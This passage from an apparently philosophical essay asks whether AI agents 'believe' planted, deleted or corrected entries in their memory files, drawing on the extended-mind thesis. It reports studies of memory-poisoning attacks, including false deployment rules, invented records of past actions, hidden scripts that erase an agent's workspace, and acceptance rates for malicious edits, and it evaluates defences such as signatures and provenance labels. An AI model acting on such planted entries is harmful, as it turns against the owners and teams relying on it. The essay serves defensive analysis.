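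The drop for GPT-4o-mini seems to come from how the system searched its records. It ranked them by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, and gave the model the three closest. The false records contained both patients' identifiers but the doctor's question contained only one, so ordinary records about that patient tended to be closer. When the researchers made the attack longer and had the system retrieve ten records, GPT-4o-mini's rate rose to 38%. A system that compares embedding vectors might rank the same records differently. The test also used only one pair of patients, one question and small, old models.

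Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very difficult in a real hospital system with millions of records. A larger, more recent test by Yang and colleagues only partly supports this. They filled their five memory systems with about 50 ordinary conversations before planting anything, which made each session safer. The planted text affected at most 5.3% of later sessions, and none with Letta, which had been the most vulnerable system in the earlier test. But an attacker who needs to succeed only once has many chances, and with Memora the agent still did what the attacker wanted at least once in 45% of the series.

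Some false records describe something the agent supposedly did. In one attack that Dash and colleagues tested, the agent read an invented account of a successful task, formatted like its own records of past work. OpenClaw stored the account in 32% of cases and HERMES in 73%, and the stored accounts influenced a later session in 12% and 35% of cases respectively. Such an account could describe last month's smooth deployment from main. It would not even be a quasi-memory in Shoemaker's sense, because no session was ever aware of the event. The record can still be quasi-endorsed, because the agent that saved it read and perhaps accepted the account.

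### Deleted entries

Most research on attacks concerns planted entries, and the clearest evidence on deletion comes from an attack that erases everything at once. In one case that Wang and colleagues designed, the owner installs an add-on that looks up internet addresses. The add-on works, but it also contains a hidden script that erases the agent's whole workspace, including its memory. The model usually runs such scripts without reading them, so the agent doesn't detect the deletion. Across all 14 cases with harmful scripts, including those that didn't delete files, the attack succeeded in 77 to 100% of runs, depending on the model.

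An owner would soon notice an empty workspace, but the loss of one entry is harder to spot because nothing in the file shows that it used to be there. If the deployment rule disappears, the agent may deploy from main.

Deleting one entry can also change the effect of another. Suppose the notes contain an old rule to deploy from the main branch and a later note that the team switched to the release branch in March. Someone who deletes the later note brings back the old rule. Otto would have the same problem if he had written the museum's new address on a separate page and lost that page.

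An attacker may be able to make entries harder to find without deleting them, by adding unimportant or repeated entries that can crowd others out of a search. Yang and colleagues found some evidence of this. After the planting, agents using three of the five memory systems became worse at answering questions about ordinary conversations stored earlier. This was a milder form of deletion, even though the planted text had a different purpose.

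### Legitimate corrections

People also change agents' memory for good reasons, and current products support this. An OpenClaw owner can edit the memory files directly or ask the agent to do it. Claude Code users can edit its saved notes, and one correction to a team's shared instruction file reaches everyone on the team. Teams normally keep code in a version-control system, which records who changed each line and when, so they can usually trace and reverse a bad edit to the shared file.

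The same openness helps attackers, because a correction and an attack can look identical to the agent. A developer might write "The team now deploys from main" because the team has changed its practice, or an outsider might make it up. Wang and colleagues sent OpenClaw matched sets of legitimate and malicious requests to update its files. The legitimate ones asked it to record information such as a refund policy or a contact's details. Without special protection, the agent made every legitimate change and between 68% and 97% of the malicious ones, depending on the model.

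A correction is legitimate if the person making it has the authority to do so, but that authority doesn't guarantee that the correction is true. An administrator may misremember which branch the team uses, and a stranger's edit may happen to be right. If Otto's sister writes down the wrong new address, he will go to the wrong street just as he would if a stranger had written it.

The past-endorsement condition doesn't distinguish corrections from attacks either. An administrator's direct edit fails the condition, and so does a stranger's. But if the agent reads a convincing forgery, finds nothing that conflicts with it and saves the false rule, that rule meets the condition, just as an entry Otto wrote after someone lied to him would.

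## Whether the agent believes a planted entry

Suppose a stranger changes "release" to "main" in the agent's memory file on Tuesday night, and nobody notices. Does the agent now believe that the team deploys from main? Clark and Chalmers likewise ask whether Otto believes information that someone has planted in his notebook. They list this among several puzzle cases and decline to give a general answer.

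The puzzle arises only while Otto is unaware of the change. According to Clark, the notebook would stop being part of Otto's mind if he found out and grew cautious, which suggests that it was part of his mind until then.

The disagreement is also limited to the time between the stranger's edit and Otto's next look at the page. Once Otto has read "51st Street" and set off, everybody can agree that he believes the museum is there, even a sceptic who says he formed the belief by reading the entry. If a planted entry counts as a standing belief, a stranger can change what Otto believes while he is asleep. In the agent's case, there may be no instance running between Tuesday night and Thursday morning, so only the larger system of model, scaffold and files could have the belief during that time.

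### The argument from present role

Clark and Chalmers's paper supplies most of an argument that the answer is yes:

1. Whether stored information is a belief depends on the role it plays now in guiding what its owner says, infers and does.
2. A planted entry that nobody has noticed plays the same role now as an entry the owner wrote.
3. So if the owner's own entries are beliefs, the planted entry is a belief too.

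We call the first step the role premise and the second the sameness premise. The conclusion is conditional, so someone who denies that Otto's honest entries are beliefs can accept both premises and still deny that Otto believes the planted entry.

Clark and Chalmers state the role premise almost in these words. They also point out that changing the notebook may completely change Otto's behaviour even if his brain stays the same, and anyone who tampers with the notebook is relying on that.

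Clark later gives the same priority to a resource's current role, whatever place the resource had in the person's development. He is replying to Ron Chrisley, who pointed out that Otto first encountered his notebook as an object, whereas children don't first encounter their own memory that way. But this reply is about the notebook as a whole. Someone could accept that the notebook is part of Otto's mind and still deny that every line in it is one of his beliefs, because some lines have the wrong history.

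### Two ways of being Twin Otto

Twin Otto wrote the wrong street in his notebook, and Clark and Chalmers say he believes the museum is on 51st Street. His case seems to support the role premise, since it implies that a false entry can be a belief. But he wrote the entry himself, so a defender of past endorsement can agree that he believes it and still deny that Otto believes a line a stranger added.

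Clark and Chalmers say only that Twin Otto "mistakenly wrote" the address, which leaves open whether he ever accepted the error. He may have misheard the address, come to believe that the museum was on 51st Street and written that down. He would then have endorsed the entry, and the story couldn't be used against someone who requires past endorsement. Or he may have believed that the museum was on 53rd Street and written "51st" by a slip of the pen, in which case he never accepted what the entry says. Clark and Chalmers would presumably give the same verdict on both versions, since Twin Otto walks to 51st Street either way.

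If a slip of the pen can give Twin Otto the belief, tampering probably can too. Rain might smudge the 3 in "53rd" so that it looks like a 1, or a stranger might change it with a pen. The page reads the same in each case and Otto goes to the same street, so it is hard to see why he should have the belief after a slip or a smudge but not after the stranger's change.

A defender of past endorsement therefore has to object at the start that the slip gave Twin Otto no standing belief about 51st Street. This is consistent, but the explanation of his walk then depends on how he came to write the entry long ago, and different lines in the same notebook need different kinds of explanation. If he misheard the address, he walked to 51st Street because he already believed the museum was there, but if his pen slipped, he formed that belief only by reading the page, as in the Otto 2-step that Clark and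 Chalmers reject.

Rupert, in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), discusses a condition that would separate the slip from the stranger's edit. It requires that the believer caused the marks in the store, rather than that he consciously endorsed them. Twin Otto's "51st" meets this condition because he caused it, but the entry the stranger altered does not. William Lycan suggested the condition to Rupert on behalf of Clark and Chalmers's view, which Lycan may not share.

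Rupert thinks this is too weak by itself, because a person can create an enormous database with one keystroke and have no idea what is in it. This is common for agents, since a single command can copy a whole archive into their notes. Rupert concludes that the believer would also need to have understood what they recorded. But then it is doubtful again whether Twin Otto believes what he wrote by a slip of the pen, because he had 53rd Street in mind when he wrote "51st".

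A software team can build a Twin Otto with two copies of the deployment agent that have the same weights and scaffold but memory files that differ by one word. The copies will deploy from different branches on Thursday, regardless of how that word got into the file.

### Whether a planted entry fits in

For agents, the sameness premise has an exact version. Let $c$ be all the text in the context window, and let $P_w(y \mid c)$ be the probability that a model with weights $w$ responds with the text $y$. Suppose that in one copy of the agent, Monday's instance made an honest mistake and saved "This team deploys from the main branch." In another copy, a stranger typed the same sentence in the same place. If everything else in the two context windows matches, then $c_{\text{own}} = c_{\text{planted}}$, and for every response $y$

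$$P_w(y \mid c_{\text{own}}) = P_w(y \mid c_{\text{planted}})$$

Individual runs can still differ, because models usually sample their words partly at random. But any given command, answer or inference is equally likely with either entry. Nobody could establish this for Inga, since it would mean comparing two brains in complete detail.

This assumes that everything else matches, and it may not. An honest entry usually comes with other records, such as a date, a line in the index and other notes from the same session. A stranger who edits a note in Claude Code but overlooks its index line may leave the two inconsistent, with "main" in one and "release" in the other.

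In *How Does the Brain Store Beliefs?*, Dennett argues that nobody could plant a single belief, because beliefs come in systems and can't be stored separately like a written sentence in a drawer. He imagines that a surgeon writes into a patient's brain the information that the patient has an older brother living in Cleveland. When the patient wakes up and the surgeon asks about siblings, the patient mentions the brother. The surgeon then asks for the brother's name. The patient may start inventing details, such as that the brother is called Alfonso and drives a taxi, in which case the surgeon must have installed something that generates many beliefs. Or the patient, who is an only child, may wonder why he said such a thing, and the supposed belief disappears. He might even keep repeating the sentence while insisting that he is an only child. Dennett says we would then conclude that he was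 stuck on a sentence, not that he believed it.

The agent might respond similarly when the planted deployment rule conflicts with its other notes. Suppose those notes record that main holds untested work and that customers receive only tested code. If a user asks how both can be true when the agent deploys from main, it might make up an explanation, or notice the conflict and drop the planted rule. It might also keep deploying from main while assuring the user that customers receive only tested code, like the patient who repeats his sentence.

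However, the other notes would contradict the entry just as much if Monday's instance had misread the log and saved "main" itself. Dennett's argument therefore counts against any entry that doesn't fit with the agent's other information, whoever wrote it. His example also exaggerates the difficulty, because a belief about having a brother is connected to many of the patient's other beliefs, while the museum's street is connected to few of Otto's. An attacker who can read the agent's notes can choose a falsehood that fits them, or plant several that support each other.

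An agent may also repeat a planted entry in its later records, as often happened when Yang and colleagues planted false text. But an entry may remain only because nobody examines it. Chao and colleagues found that models often fail to notice when a newer note undermines an older one, so an agent can keep acting on a planted rule that it would reject if it thought about it briefly.

Researchers could tell these cases apart with the question about a bug in main, which also shows whether an agent accepts a rule or only obeys it. If the agent prepares to deploy from main but still says that the next deployment won't pass the bug on to customers, the rule is affecting that one action and nothing else. The fair comparison is with an agent that saved the same false rule by mistake, because a true rule would fit the deployment log better than a false one.

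Clark says that he and Chalmers favour a coarse notion of the role a belief has to play. The owner must typically trust the information, and it must guide choice, reasoning and behaviour in roughly the usual ways, well enough for the owner to get along in a human community without constant misunderstandings. A planted rule that guides deployments and the agent's answers to most related questions would meet this standard even if the agent missed an inference now and then, as people do.

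Whether the agent believes an entry it hasn't yet read depends partly on what it would do on reading it. If it would reject the planted rule as soon as it opened the log, the rule is in its memory but was never one of its beliefs, just as a memory that Inga regularly rejects isn't one of hers.

People with blindsight deny seeing things in part of their visual field but do better than chance when they have to guess about them. In *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, Aizawa suggests that these people believe something they don't endorse. Daniel Weiskopf replies that they are guessing, and that a guess is neither a belief nor an endorsement. An agent could be in a similar state if the planted word made it more likely to deploy from main, but it still answered every question about the team's practice with "release". The planted entry would then influence the agent without the agent accepting it.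 If an honest entry led the agent to act and answer consistently, the sameness premise would fail.

### Verdicts for the five routes

In the table below, the larger system of model, scaffold and files takes Otto's place, and the agent accepts what it retrieves without checking.

| Route | Consultation | Availability | Automatic endorsement | Past endorsement | Does the agent believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
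| **Direct edit:** a stranger changes "release" to "main" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, unless past endorsement is necessary |
| **Deception:** the agent reads a false policy document, finds nothing against it and saves a note | Yes, if it opens the note | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **False record:** a stranger adds an invented deployment from main to a searchable store | Yes, if it searches | Yes, if the search finds the record | Yes | No | As for the direct edit, but only about the invented event |
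| **Deletion:** the rule disappears | No entry | No entry | No entry | No entry | No new belief, and the old one is gone |
| **Correction:** a developer types "main" after the team changes its practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | As for the direct edit |

After the stranger edits the rule directly, the scaffold still loads the file at the same moment, and the agent still trusts it. Most of the sentence is there because the agent once accepted it, but the stranger added the word that sends the agent to the wrong branch. Whether the agent believes the planted rule therefore depends only on whether belief requires past endorsement. If past endorsement merely strengthens the case for a belief, the agent believes the planted rule, though less clearly than it believed the original.

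The agent that saves the false policy meets all four conditions as Clark and Chalmers word them, since it can count as having endorsed the policy even if it had poor grounds for accepting it or someone arranged for it to do so. A note that the agent saved only because hidden text ordered it to might not meet the endorsement condition, because the agent might have written it without assessing it.

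So the lie is a clearer case of belief than the developer's honest correction, which fails one condition. The conditions are only meant to pick out beliefs, not to keep bad information out. If a friend lies to Inga about the museum's address and she accepts it, she believes the lie, and any correct account of belief has to include that case.

A false record of one successful deployment from main produces a different belief from a false rule. At most, the agent believes that this deployment took place. It may infer that the team deploys from main, but a careful agent might not. The record doesn't meet the condition of past endorsement if a stranger put it directly in the store. If the agent read the invented account somewhere, assessed it and saved it, the record meets the condition, as the false policy does.

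Deleting an entry normally removes a belief without adding one. If the rule was stored nowhere else, the larger system no longer believes that the team deploys from release, just as Inga would lose her belief if she forgot the address for good. If the agent then deploys from main, it is relying on general knowledge that the attacker didn't put there.

Suppose an attacker deletes the note about the switch to release, which brings back the old rule about main. If the agent saved the old rule because it had accepted it, that rule still meets the fourth condition, since Clark and Chalmers require only endorsement "at some point in the past". An attacker can therefore leave the agent with a false belief that meets all four conditions just by deleting an entry.

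The conclusion about the stranger's edit also applies to the developer's correction, because the developer bypassed the agent too. It seems odd that whether the developer typed the new rule into the file or the conversation should affect how clear it is what the agent believes.

Legitimate corrections could still count as beliefs if the believer endorsed them in advance. Otto might ask his sister to keep his addresses up to date, and so endorse whatever she writes. But an example of Rupert's counts against this proposal, although he aimed it at Clark's earlier suggestion that outside resources must be "personally tailored" to their user. Rupert imagines that Otto is a king who orders his subjects to compile a telephone directory for him, and hopes nobody would say that this is enough to make every number in it one of Otto's beliefs. Endorsement in advance would have the same effect as the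 king's order, so a team that configured its agent to accept all edits from administrators would give it a belief for every line they wrote.

### Implanted beliefs and false memories

When discussing reliability, Clark and Chalmers say that the mere possibility of a surgeon tampering with Inga's brain is no reason to deny that she believes what she remembers. They don't discuss what she would believe after such an operation.

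Suppose the surgeon replaces Inga's memory of the museum's address, so that she would recall 51st Street with her usual confidence. The new address, unlike the brother in Cleveland, would fit the rest of her beliefs. She has never consciously accepted it, but it seems natural to say that she believes the museum is on 51st Street even before she first recalls it.

A psychologist can produce a similar result without surgery. Clark imagines that Otto has seen a car accident and kept the colour of a car in his biological memory, and that an experimenter manipulates him into remembering it wrongly. The false colour then guides his answers and further beliefs as a true memory would. This trick wouldn't have worked if Otto had written the colour in his notebook, though others might have. Clark says elsewhere that psychologists can generate "false beliefs" in biological memory, so he evidently counts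 the results as beliefs.

Whether the false memory meets the condition of past endorsement depends on how it arose. If the experimenter asks how fast the red car was going, and Otto accepts in passing that the car was red, this is ordinary deception. If the question changes his memory without his ever accepting that the car was red, the case is closer to the surgeon's.

The Parity Principle doesn't settle whether Inga believes the address the surgeon implanted, because it applies only when we have no hesitation about the case inside the head, and some people will hesitate about this one. But if we say she does believe it, then denying that Otto believes the planted address merely because his is on paper would go against the spirit of the principle. Someone who thinks belief requires past endorsement can consistently deny the belief in both cases.

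Denying both has an implausible consequence, as the case of a witness with a false memory shows. She tells the police that the car was red, and a month later she tells the court the same thing. By then she has consciously accepted that it was red, but her acceptance isn't why she has the memory (unless repeating it has preserved it). If a standing belief strictly required past endorsement, including the causal link, she would have no standing belief about the car's colour, however often she repeated it. She would form the belief afresh each time someone asked. Few people would describe an honest but mistaken witness that way.

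A false memory of the car may pick up details over the weeks, whereas a planted entry stays as the stranger wrote it. This difference doesn't depend on where each is stored, and it may make the entry do worse under questioning like Dennett's. Clark compares the two only at retrieval, so for him it is enough if the entry connects with the agent's other information when the agent uses it.

### Belief, ownership and justification

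People may hesitate to say that the agent believes a planted rule partly because they doubt that the belief is the agent's own or that the agent is justified in holding it, but these questions are separate from whether the agent believes the rule.

A belief can be someone's own simply in the sense that they have it. The address the surgeon implants is Inga's in this sense, since it guides only her. Martin Davies questioned whether notebook entries can belong to Otto even in this sense, because anyone can read a notebook, whereas people seem to have special access to their own beliefs. Clark replied that private access is just a fact about how human memory happens to work. If scientists found a way for other people to access his memories, those memories would still be his.

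That reply is about other people reading Otto's notebook, not writing in it. Tampering matters more to another sense of "own", in which a belief is someone's own if it came from their own judgement. The implanted address isn't Inga's own in this sense, and the stranger's rule isn't the agent's. The rule that the agent saved after assessing the false policy is its own, even though somebody set out to mislead it. Past endorsement looks more like a condition for this kind of ownership than for belief, which may be why the condition seems so reasonable in Otto's case.

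The distinction affects where a team should look for the fault after a bad deployment. If the agent saved a false policy, it misjudged a document in Monday's session. If a stranger edited the file, the agent misjudged nothing when the entry was made, though it may have been too trusting in Thursday's session. The distinction also affects what a stranger does to Otto by writing in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes have "the same moral significance as interfering with their person". If planted entries are beliefs, the stranger has bypassed Otto's judgement and changed what he believes, as the surgeon did to Inga, rather than just leaving misleading information where he will find it.

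Justification is also a separate question, because people can believe things without good reason and can have good reasons for false beliefs. If Twin Otto misheard the address from a friend who is usually right, he may have been justified in writing down what he heard. An agent that examined a convincing forgery and found nothing wrong with it may also have been justified in saving it.

The direct edit and the developer's correction are harder to compare, because they can leave the same sentence in the same place. If justification depends only on what the agent can tell from its context window, Thursday's instance is equally justified in relying on either. If it depends on where the information came from, the instance has better support when a developer who knows the team's practice made the change. If the stranger happened to write "main" on the day the team switched to it, the agent's belief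 would be true only by luck, and most philosophers would not call that knowledge.

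## Whether exposure to tampering disqualifies the whole file

A stranger who can change the deployment rule can probably change other entries too, which raises doubt about the whole file, including its true entries. Perhaps a store that outsiders can alter is the wrong kind of thing to hold anyone's beliefs.

### Sterelny's argument from shared space

*Externalism, epistemic artefacts and the extended mind* (Sterelny, 2004) raises this doubt about diaries, Filofaxes and navigation instruments. People keep these in a space they share with others, some of whom would gain by deceiving them, so anyone who relies on a record kept there has to guard against sabotage.

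Clark quotes him as saying that the body's cooperating parts, by contrast, are "under selection for reliability". Evolution favours parts that send each other accurate signals, so these signals need less and less checking. The senses work under worse conditions, because other animals hide and mislead, so a cat crossing a lawn may stop and look hard even when the way seems clear.

Members of one's own group can mislead too. *The cognitive cost of extending an evolutionary mind into the environment* (Parsell, 2005) repeats an example from Sterelny's earlier work. A young baboon sees an adolescent dig up a tuber, and screams as if attacked. Its mother hears the scream correctly but is deceived by it, so she chases the adolescent away and the young baboon gets the tuber.

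Sterelny therefore proposes a difference between Otto and Inga that is more fundamental than where their information is stored. If people need to guard against tampering when they read a notebook but not when they recall a memory, there is a real boundary between a person's mind and their tools. The boundary falls near the skin, but it exists because of this difference in the need for guarding.

The argument seems even stronger for memory files. Otto carries his notebook with him, but other people and programs may be able to write to an agent's files, and the agent may save what it reads in a stranger's email.

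### The surgeon and the magician

Clark and Chalmers answer the objection that Inga's memory is safer than Otto's notebook, which anyone could take, by pointing out that a surgeon could tamper with her brain too. This works against someone who thinks that a belief must be impossible to tamper with. It doesn't answer Sterelny's argument that deception is common enough in shared space for people to need defences, because tampering by surgeons is so rare that hardly anyone needs a defence against it.

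In a later paper, Clark replies directly to Sterelny. He agrees that people check much of what they perceive, but denies that they check all of it. In experiments on change blindness, people watching a short film often don't notice when a large part of the scene changes while they are attending to something else. Stage magicians exploit the same weakness. Clark argues that people rely on the visible scene as a substitute for memory, because scenes seldom change while they aren't paying attention and the occasional mistake does less harm than constant checking would. So people trust some of what they perceive as readily as Sterelny says they trust internal signals.

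Clark concludes from this that the less a user actually guards against deception by a source, the more the source works like memory rather than perception. By this rule, the notebook would stop being part of Otto's mind if he noticed tampering and grew cautious. The rule applies to brains too. People who suspect that aliens are inserting thoughts into their heads begin to treat their own thoughts with the caution they usually reserve for perception.

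Sterelny could answer that the test is how easily someone could deceive Otto, whether or not Otto worries about it. Clark finds this reply unprincipled, since an alien who could act directly on his brain cells could deceive him about anything. He suggests that the relevant standard is something like our "ecologically normal" level of vulnerability, and that our actual habits of checking are a good guide to it. If Otto doesn't worry about tricksters who copy his handwriting, perhaps the notebook is as secure as it needs to be.

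That last step assumes that people's caution roughly matches their risk. This is plausible for Otto, who would presumably grow wary after going to the wrong street a few times. Clark also concedes that information in public space probably never works quite like information in the brain. But he thinks demanding an exact match would be too strict, since the details may differ between people and even from hour to hour.

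### Deceived agents pass and warned agents fail

Clark's rule may seem to give backward results for agents. An agent that suspects nothing passes even while a stranger is deceiving it. If its user warns that someone may have altered its notes, the agent becomes cautious and fails, even if nobody has touched the file.

This is less strange if the rule is about which sources work as memory rather than which deserve trust. If a doctor wrongly told Inga that her memory was failing, she too might stop relying on it. But an agent's attitude can change much faster than hers. One line in a system message may make it cautious, and it would trust the file again in the next session without that line. If the believer is the larger system of model, scaffold and files, it could lose a whole file of beliefs in one session and regain them in the next.

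The obvious way to make a warning about tampering last is to save it in the memory file, but then the agent has to trust the file to learn that the file shouldn't be trusted. An attacker could also write a false warning, which could make the agent doubt every sound entry without changing any of them.

A normal level of vulnerability is also harder to define for an agent. A personal agent may open web pages and strangers' emails every day, some of which contain text designed to mislead it. The standard could be the conditions the model was trained in, those most agents are used in, or those of the particular agent, which may work on a private project and read nothing from outside. The same file might be as secure as normal by one standard and badly exposed by another.

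Daily exposure to hostile text doesn't by itself disqualify an agent's memory file. Inga hears lies and reads advertisements, and we still count her memory as part of her mind. She has some protection because she can judge what she hears before she believes it. The agent's file is more exposed than her memory if the agent saves false claims more readily than she would accept them, or if other people can write to the file directly.

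Clark's advice to look at actual habits of checking is less useful for agents. Clark expects a user's guardedness to match the actual risk, but an agent's can easily differ from it. An instance doesn't remember how often its notes misled earlier instances. Its caution comes largely from training, and the same weights may run on a locked-down server and in an assistant that reads strangers' email. So if an agent accepts its notes without worry, that is weak evidence that they are secure.

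### How a guard can leave trust intact

A team might respond to a risky file by making the agent check it more, but Parsell identifies a tension between checking and automatic acceptance. Otto's notebook has to be reliable, and he has to accept what he reads in it more or less automatically. If others may deceive him, he can keep the notebook reliable only by guarding against them. But if that means checking each entry, he no longer accepts the entries automatically.

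Clark (2015), in *What 'Extended Me' Knows*, describes a similar problem in the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that people know something only if they got it right through their own cognitive ability. One of them, Pritchard, therefore describes Otto as noticing that his memory is fading and deliberately choosing the notebook to make up for it. Clark objects that the more carefully Otto manages the notebook, the less it resembles memory, which people mostly use without thinking about it. Otto may use the notebook deliberately at first, but he must eventually stop having to think about it. Clark's solution is checking that happens outside the person's awareness.

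Parsell argues that a guard threatens automatic acceptance only if it takes up the user's attention, and he describes two kinds that don't. The first is built into how the user processes information. In a highly distributed neural network, each unit helps represent many pieces of information, and everything the network has learned affects all its processing. If a user with such a network has learned to be wary of cheats, that wariness operates whenever it is relevant, without an extra step.

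Language models are neural networks too, so this solution could apply to them. A model would have a guard against tampering if it gave less weight to an odd-looking note as it read, without stopping to reason about it. But Parsell's argument shows only that such a guard would take no extra processing if a network had one. Leading models readily follow false sentences that have no source, so their training doesn't seem to have given them much protection of this kind.

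The second kind of guard is in the environment. Otto could spot an insertion because it wouldn't be in his handwriting, as Sterelny himself accepts. People can also write in code, protect a phone with a password, and keep a copy of its contents elsewhere. Parsell includes copies because a thief can take his diary but not his brain. With these guards in place, the owner doesn't have to check each entry.

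He suggests more tentatively that people can also rely on each other's memories without such devices. Checking up on a partner can harm the relationship and make it less dependable, so here trust and reliability support each other. That argument doesn't extend to files, because checking a file doesn't make it less dependable.

### Guards for memory files

Developers can build similar guards into the scaffold. Write permissions determine who can change a file. Signatures, like handwriting, can reveal that someone else has altered an entry. When the agent saves an entry, the scaffold computes a short code from the text and a secret key, and it checks the code when it loads the entry. If someone without the key changes "release" to "main", the code no longer matches the text. Provenance labels record where an entry came from, such as a user's message or a web page. A separate program can also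 vet entries before the scaffold stores them or passes them to the model.

| Guard | Counterpart for a notebook | Protects against a stranger's edit? | Protects against a lie the agent saves itself? | Must the model doubt its notes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write permissions | A lock | Yes, unless the stranger gains access | No | No |
| Signed entries | Otto's handwriting | Yes, unless the stranger has the key | No | No |
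| Provenance labels | A margin note on who told him | If the stranger can't forge the label | If the label keeps the original source | Not if the scaffold uses the labels |
| Checking program | A secretary who reads the pages first | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Instruction to doubt the notes | A warning on the cover | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |

A signature shows that an entry hasn't changed since the scaffold signed it, but not that the entry is true. If the agent accepted a forged policy and saved a note about it, the scaffold would sign that note like any other. Signing each entry separately also wouldn't show whether one was missing. To detect that, the scaffold would have to sign the whole list of entries or keep a copy, as Parsell recommends for phones.

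Only one of these guards, telling the model to doubt its notes, has to weaken automatic acceptance to work. It may not work well, either, since some of the models that Jeripity Venkata told to use their own knowledge still often followed the false sentence. An agent that doubts the deployment rule also can't fall back on its training, so it has to look for other evidence or guess.

### The cost in good entries

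A guard that rejected every entry would stop every attack, so a fair test also has to count the good entries a guard rejects. Sunil and colleagues designed a program that gives each candidate entry a trust score, and their evaluation counts the entries it accepts and rejects as well as the attacks it blocks. The scores also fall with age, so a sound deployment rule's score could in principle drop below the threshold just because the rule is old.

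In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) measured these effects on Aegis, a memory system from the author's own company. The test used 120 questions about long chat histories. For each question, a language model wrote three short exchanges that asserted a false answer, such as that a user with 20 Spotify playlists has 15. These false exchanges made up about 1.2% of the stored exchanges and reduced the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%.

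Aegis checks entries before it stores them, using fixed rules and, in some cases, a language model. It rejected none of the 360 false exchanges, but in a comparison with other checkers it did well on the attacks it was built to detect.

| Checker | Hidden instructions caught | Harmless sentences with suspicious words rejected | Ordinary text rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 | 66.0% | 42.8% | 3.9% |
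| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0.0% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge | 93.2% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Aegis, fixed rules only | 62.0% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Aegis with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% | 3.5% | 0.1% |

Karunanidhi's summary pairs the 83.2% with a 1.5% rejection rate, but that rate is for the version without a language model. The third column matters to a team whose notes are about security, because a checker that rejects two in five sentences on the subject would lose much of what the agent needs to remember. While storing the chat histories, Aegis also rejected 109 of 124,462 genuine exchanges because they contained text that looked like passwords. None of the 109 came from a session that contained an answer.

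This kind of checker can't detect a sentence that is merely false. To reject the wrong number of playlists, it would need the right number, and then the agent wouldn't need the memory. Karunanidhi concludes that any program that looks only at the text has this limit. A program with other evidence, such as the deployment log, could reject a false note that the team deploys from main.

Aegis also uses provenance labels when it ranks entries for retrieval. Leaving out some smaller terms, an entry's score is

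$$w_s \cdot \text{sim} + w_t \cdot \tau$$

where $\text{sim}$ is the entry's similarity to the query and $\tau$ is the trust value of its source, which is 0 for untrusted sources and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. The weights $w_s$ and $w_t$ set how much each counts. Suppose an untrusted entry is more similar to the query than a trusted one by an amount $\Delta$. It gains $w_s\Delta$ from similarity and loses $0.7w_t$ on trust, so it ranks higher if

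$$\Delta > \frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}$$

With Aegis's original weights ($w_t = 0.15$ and $w_s = 0.60$), the right-hand side is 0.175. The false exchanges repeated the wording of the questions, which gave them a larger advantage, 0.32, so the labels made no significant difference. With $w_t = 0.35$ and $w_s = 0.45$, the right-hand side rises to 0.544, and a false exchange ranked first for only 2% of the questions.

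Karunanidhi then tested what happened when some of the untrusted entries were good ones. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| What the store contained | Labels ignored | Stronger weight on labels |
|---|---|---|
| False exchanges as the only untrusted entries | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| False exchanges, plus many harmless but irrelevant untrusted entries | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| No false exchanges, but the entries with the answers labelled untrusted | 85.8% | 4.2% |

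The second row makes the defence look better than it is, because none of the harmless untrusted entries contained an answer, so removing them also removed distractions. In the third row, the stronger weight kept every entry with an answer out of the results for all 120 questions. The model declined to answer in 96.2% of cases, which is better than making up an answer.

This last result shows that a guard in the environment can avoid Parsell's tension and still deprive the agent of its beliefs. The model didn't have to doubt or check anything, so the guard left automatic endorsement intact. But the good entries no longer appeared when they were relevant, so they failed the availability condition.

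Few real systems would receive all their useful information from untrusted sources. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be roughly proportional, so a system that gets 10% of its evidence from such sources would lose about 10% of its answerable questions. A better design might reserve some space for untrusted text but limit its share of what is retrieved, though Karunanidhi hasn't tested this. The tests also used a simple attack that didn't adapt to the defence.

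*Forget to Improve* (2026) reports a better result for provenance, with small models that can run on a user's own device. Attacks on the agent's memory succeeded about 80% of the time without a provenance check and never with one, and genuine entries stayed in the store. No attack got past the check because of how the test worked. The attack could reach the store only through the check, which scored every planted entry below the threshold. When the attacker forged an entry's origin, the protection gradually weakened.

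The labels therefore have to be right. According to *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), a confident tone can fool a program that judges trust from an entry's content. The proposed remedy is to use the lower of two scores:

$$\text{trust} = \min(\text{provenance}, \text{content})$$

Good writing then can't make an entry more trusted than its source. The system also tracks sources through intermediate steps, so the agent's summary of an untrusted web page remains untrusted.

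Without such tracking, an attacker can disguise where an entry came from. The agent may summarise the attacker's text in its own words, a trusted tool may repeat it, or the attacker may invent evidence that seems to confirm it (Louck 2026, as described by Karunanidhi). Louck argues that the system must permanently record an entry's origin when first storing it, and reports that such a design stopped every attack without any loss of legitimate use.

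### Whether the checker belongs to the agent

If the current instance takes Otto's place, a checking program in the scaffold is outside the agent, like a secretary who goes through Otto's notebook every morning and crosses out doubtful lines. The instance can accept whatever remains without checking it, so it still meets the condition of automatic endorsement.

If the larger system takes Otto's place, the checker is one of its parts and resembles the source monitoring in Inga's head. Clark treats strong defences as a mark of perception, and checking every entry is a strong defence. This may not count against the system, though, because his later idea of checking below the level of awareness suggests that what matters is whether the agent has to treat the file as needing careful handling. The closest thing an agent has to such handling is probably the model's reasoning about whether to believe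 a note, so a checker that runs without the model would be like Inga's unnoticed monitoring. Aegis's fixed rules come close to this, since they take only tens of microseconds per entry and don't call a language model.

The timing of the check also matters. A program that vets an entry before storing it does what Inga does when she decides whether to believe a friend, and nobody counts that against her memory afterwards. Sterelny would still be right that guarding begins at a boundary between contested and trusted information, but that boundary would lie between the web and the trusted file rather than at the edge of the model. This depends on how good the checker is, though. Aegis let every false exchange through, so its check gave the agent no reason to trust the stored entries more than their sources.

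### Suspicion of one entry or source

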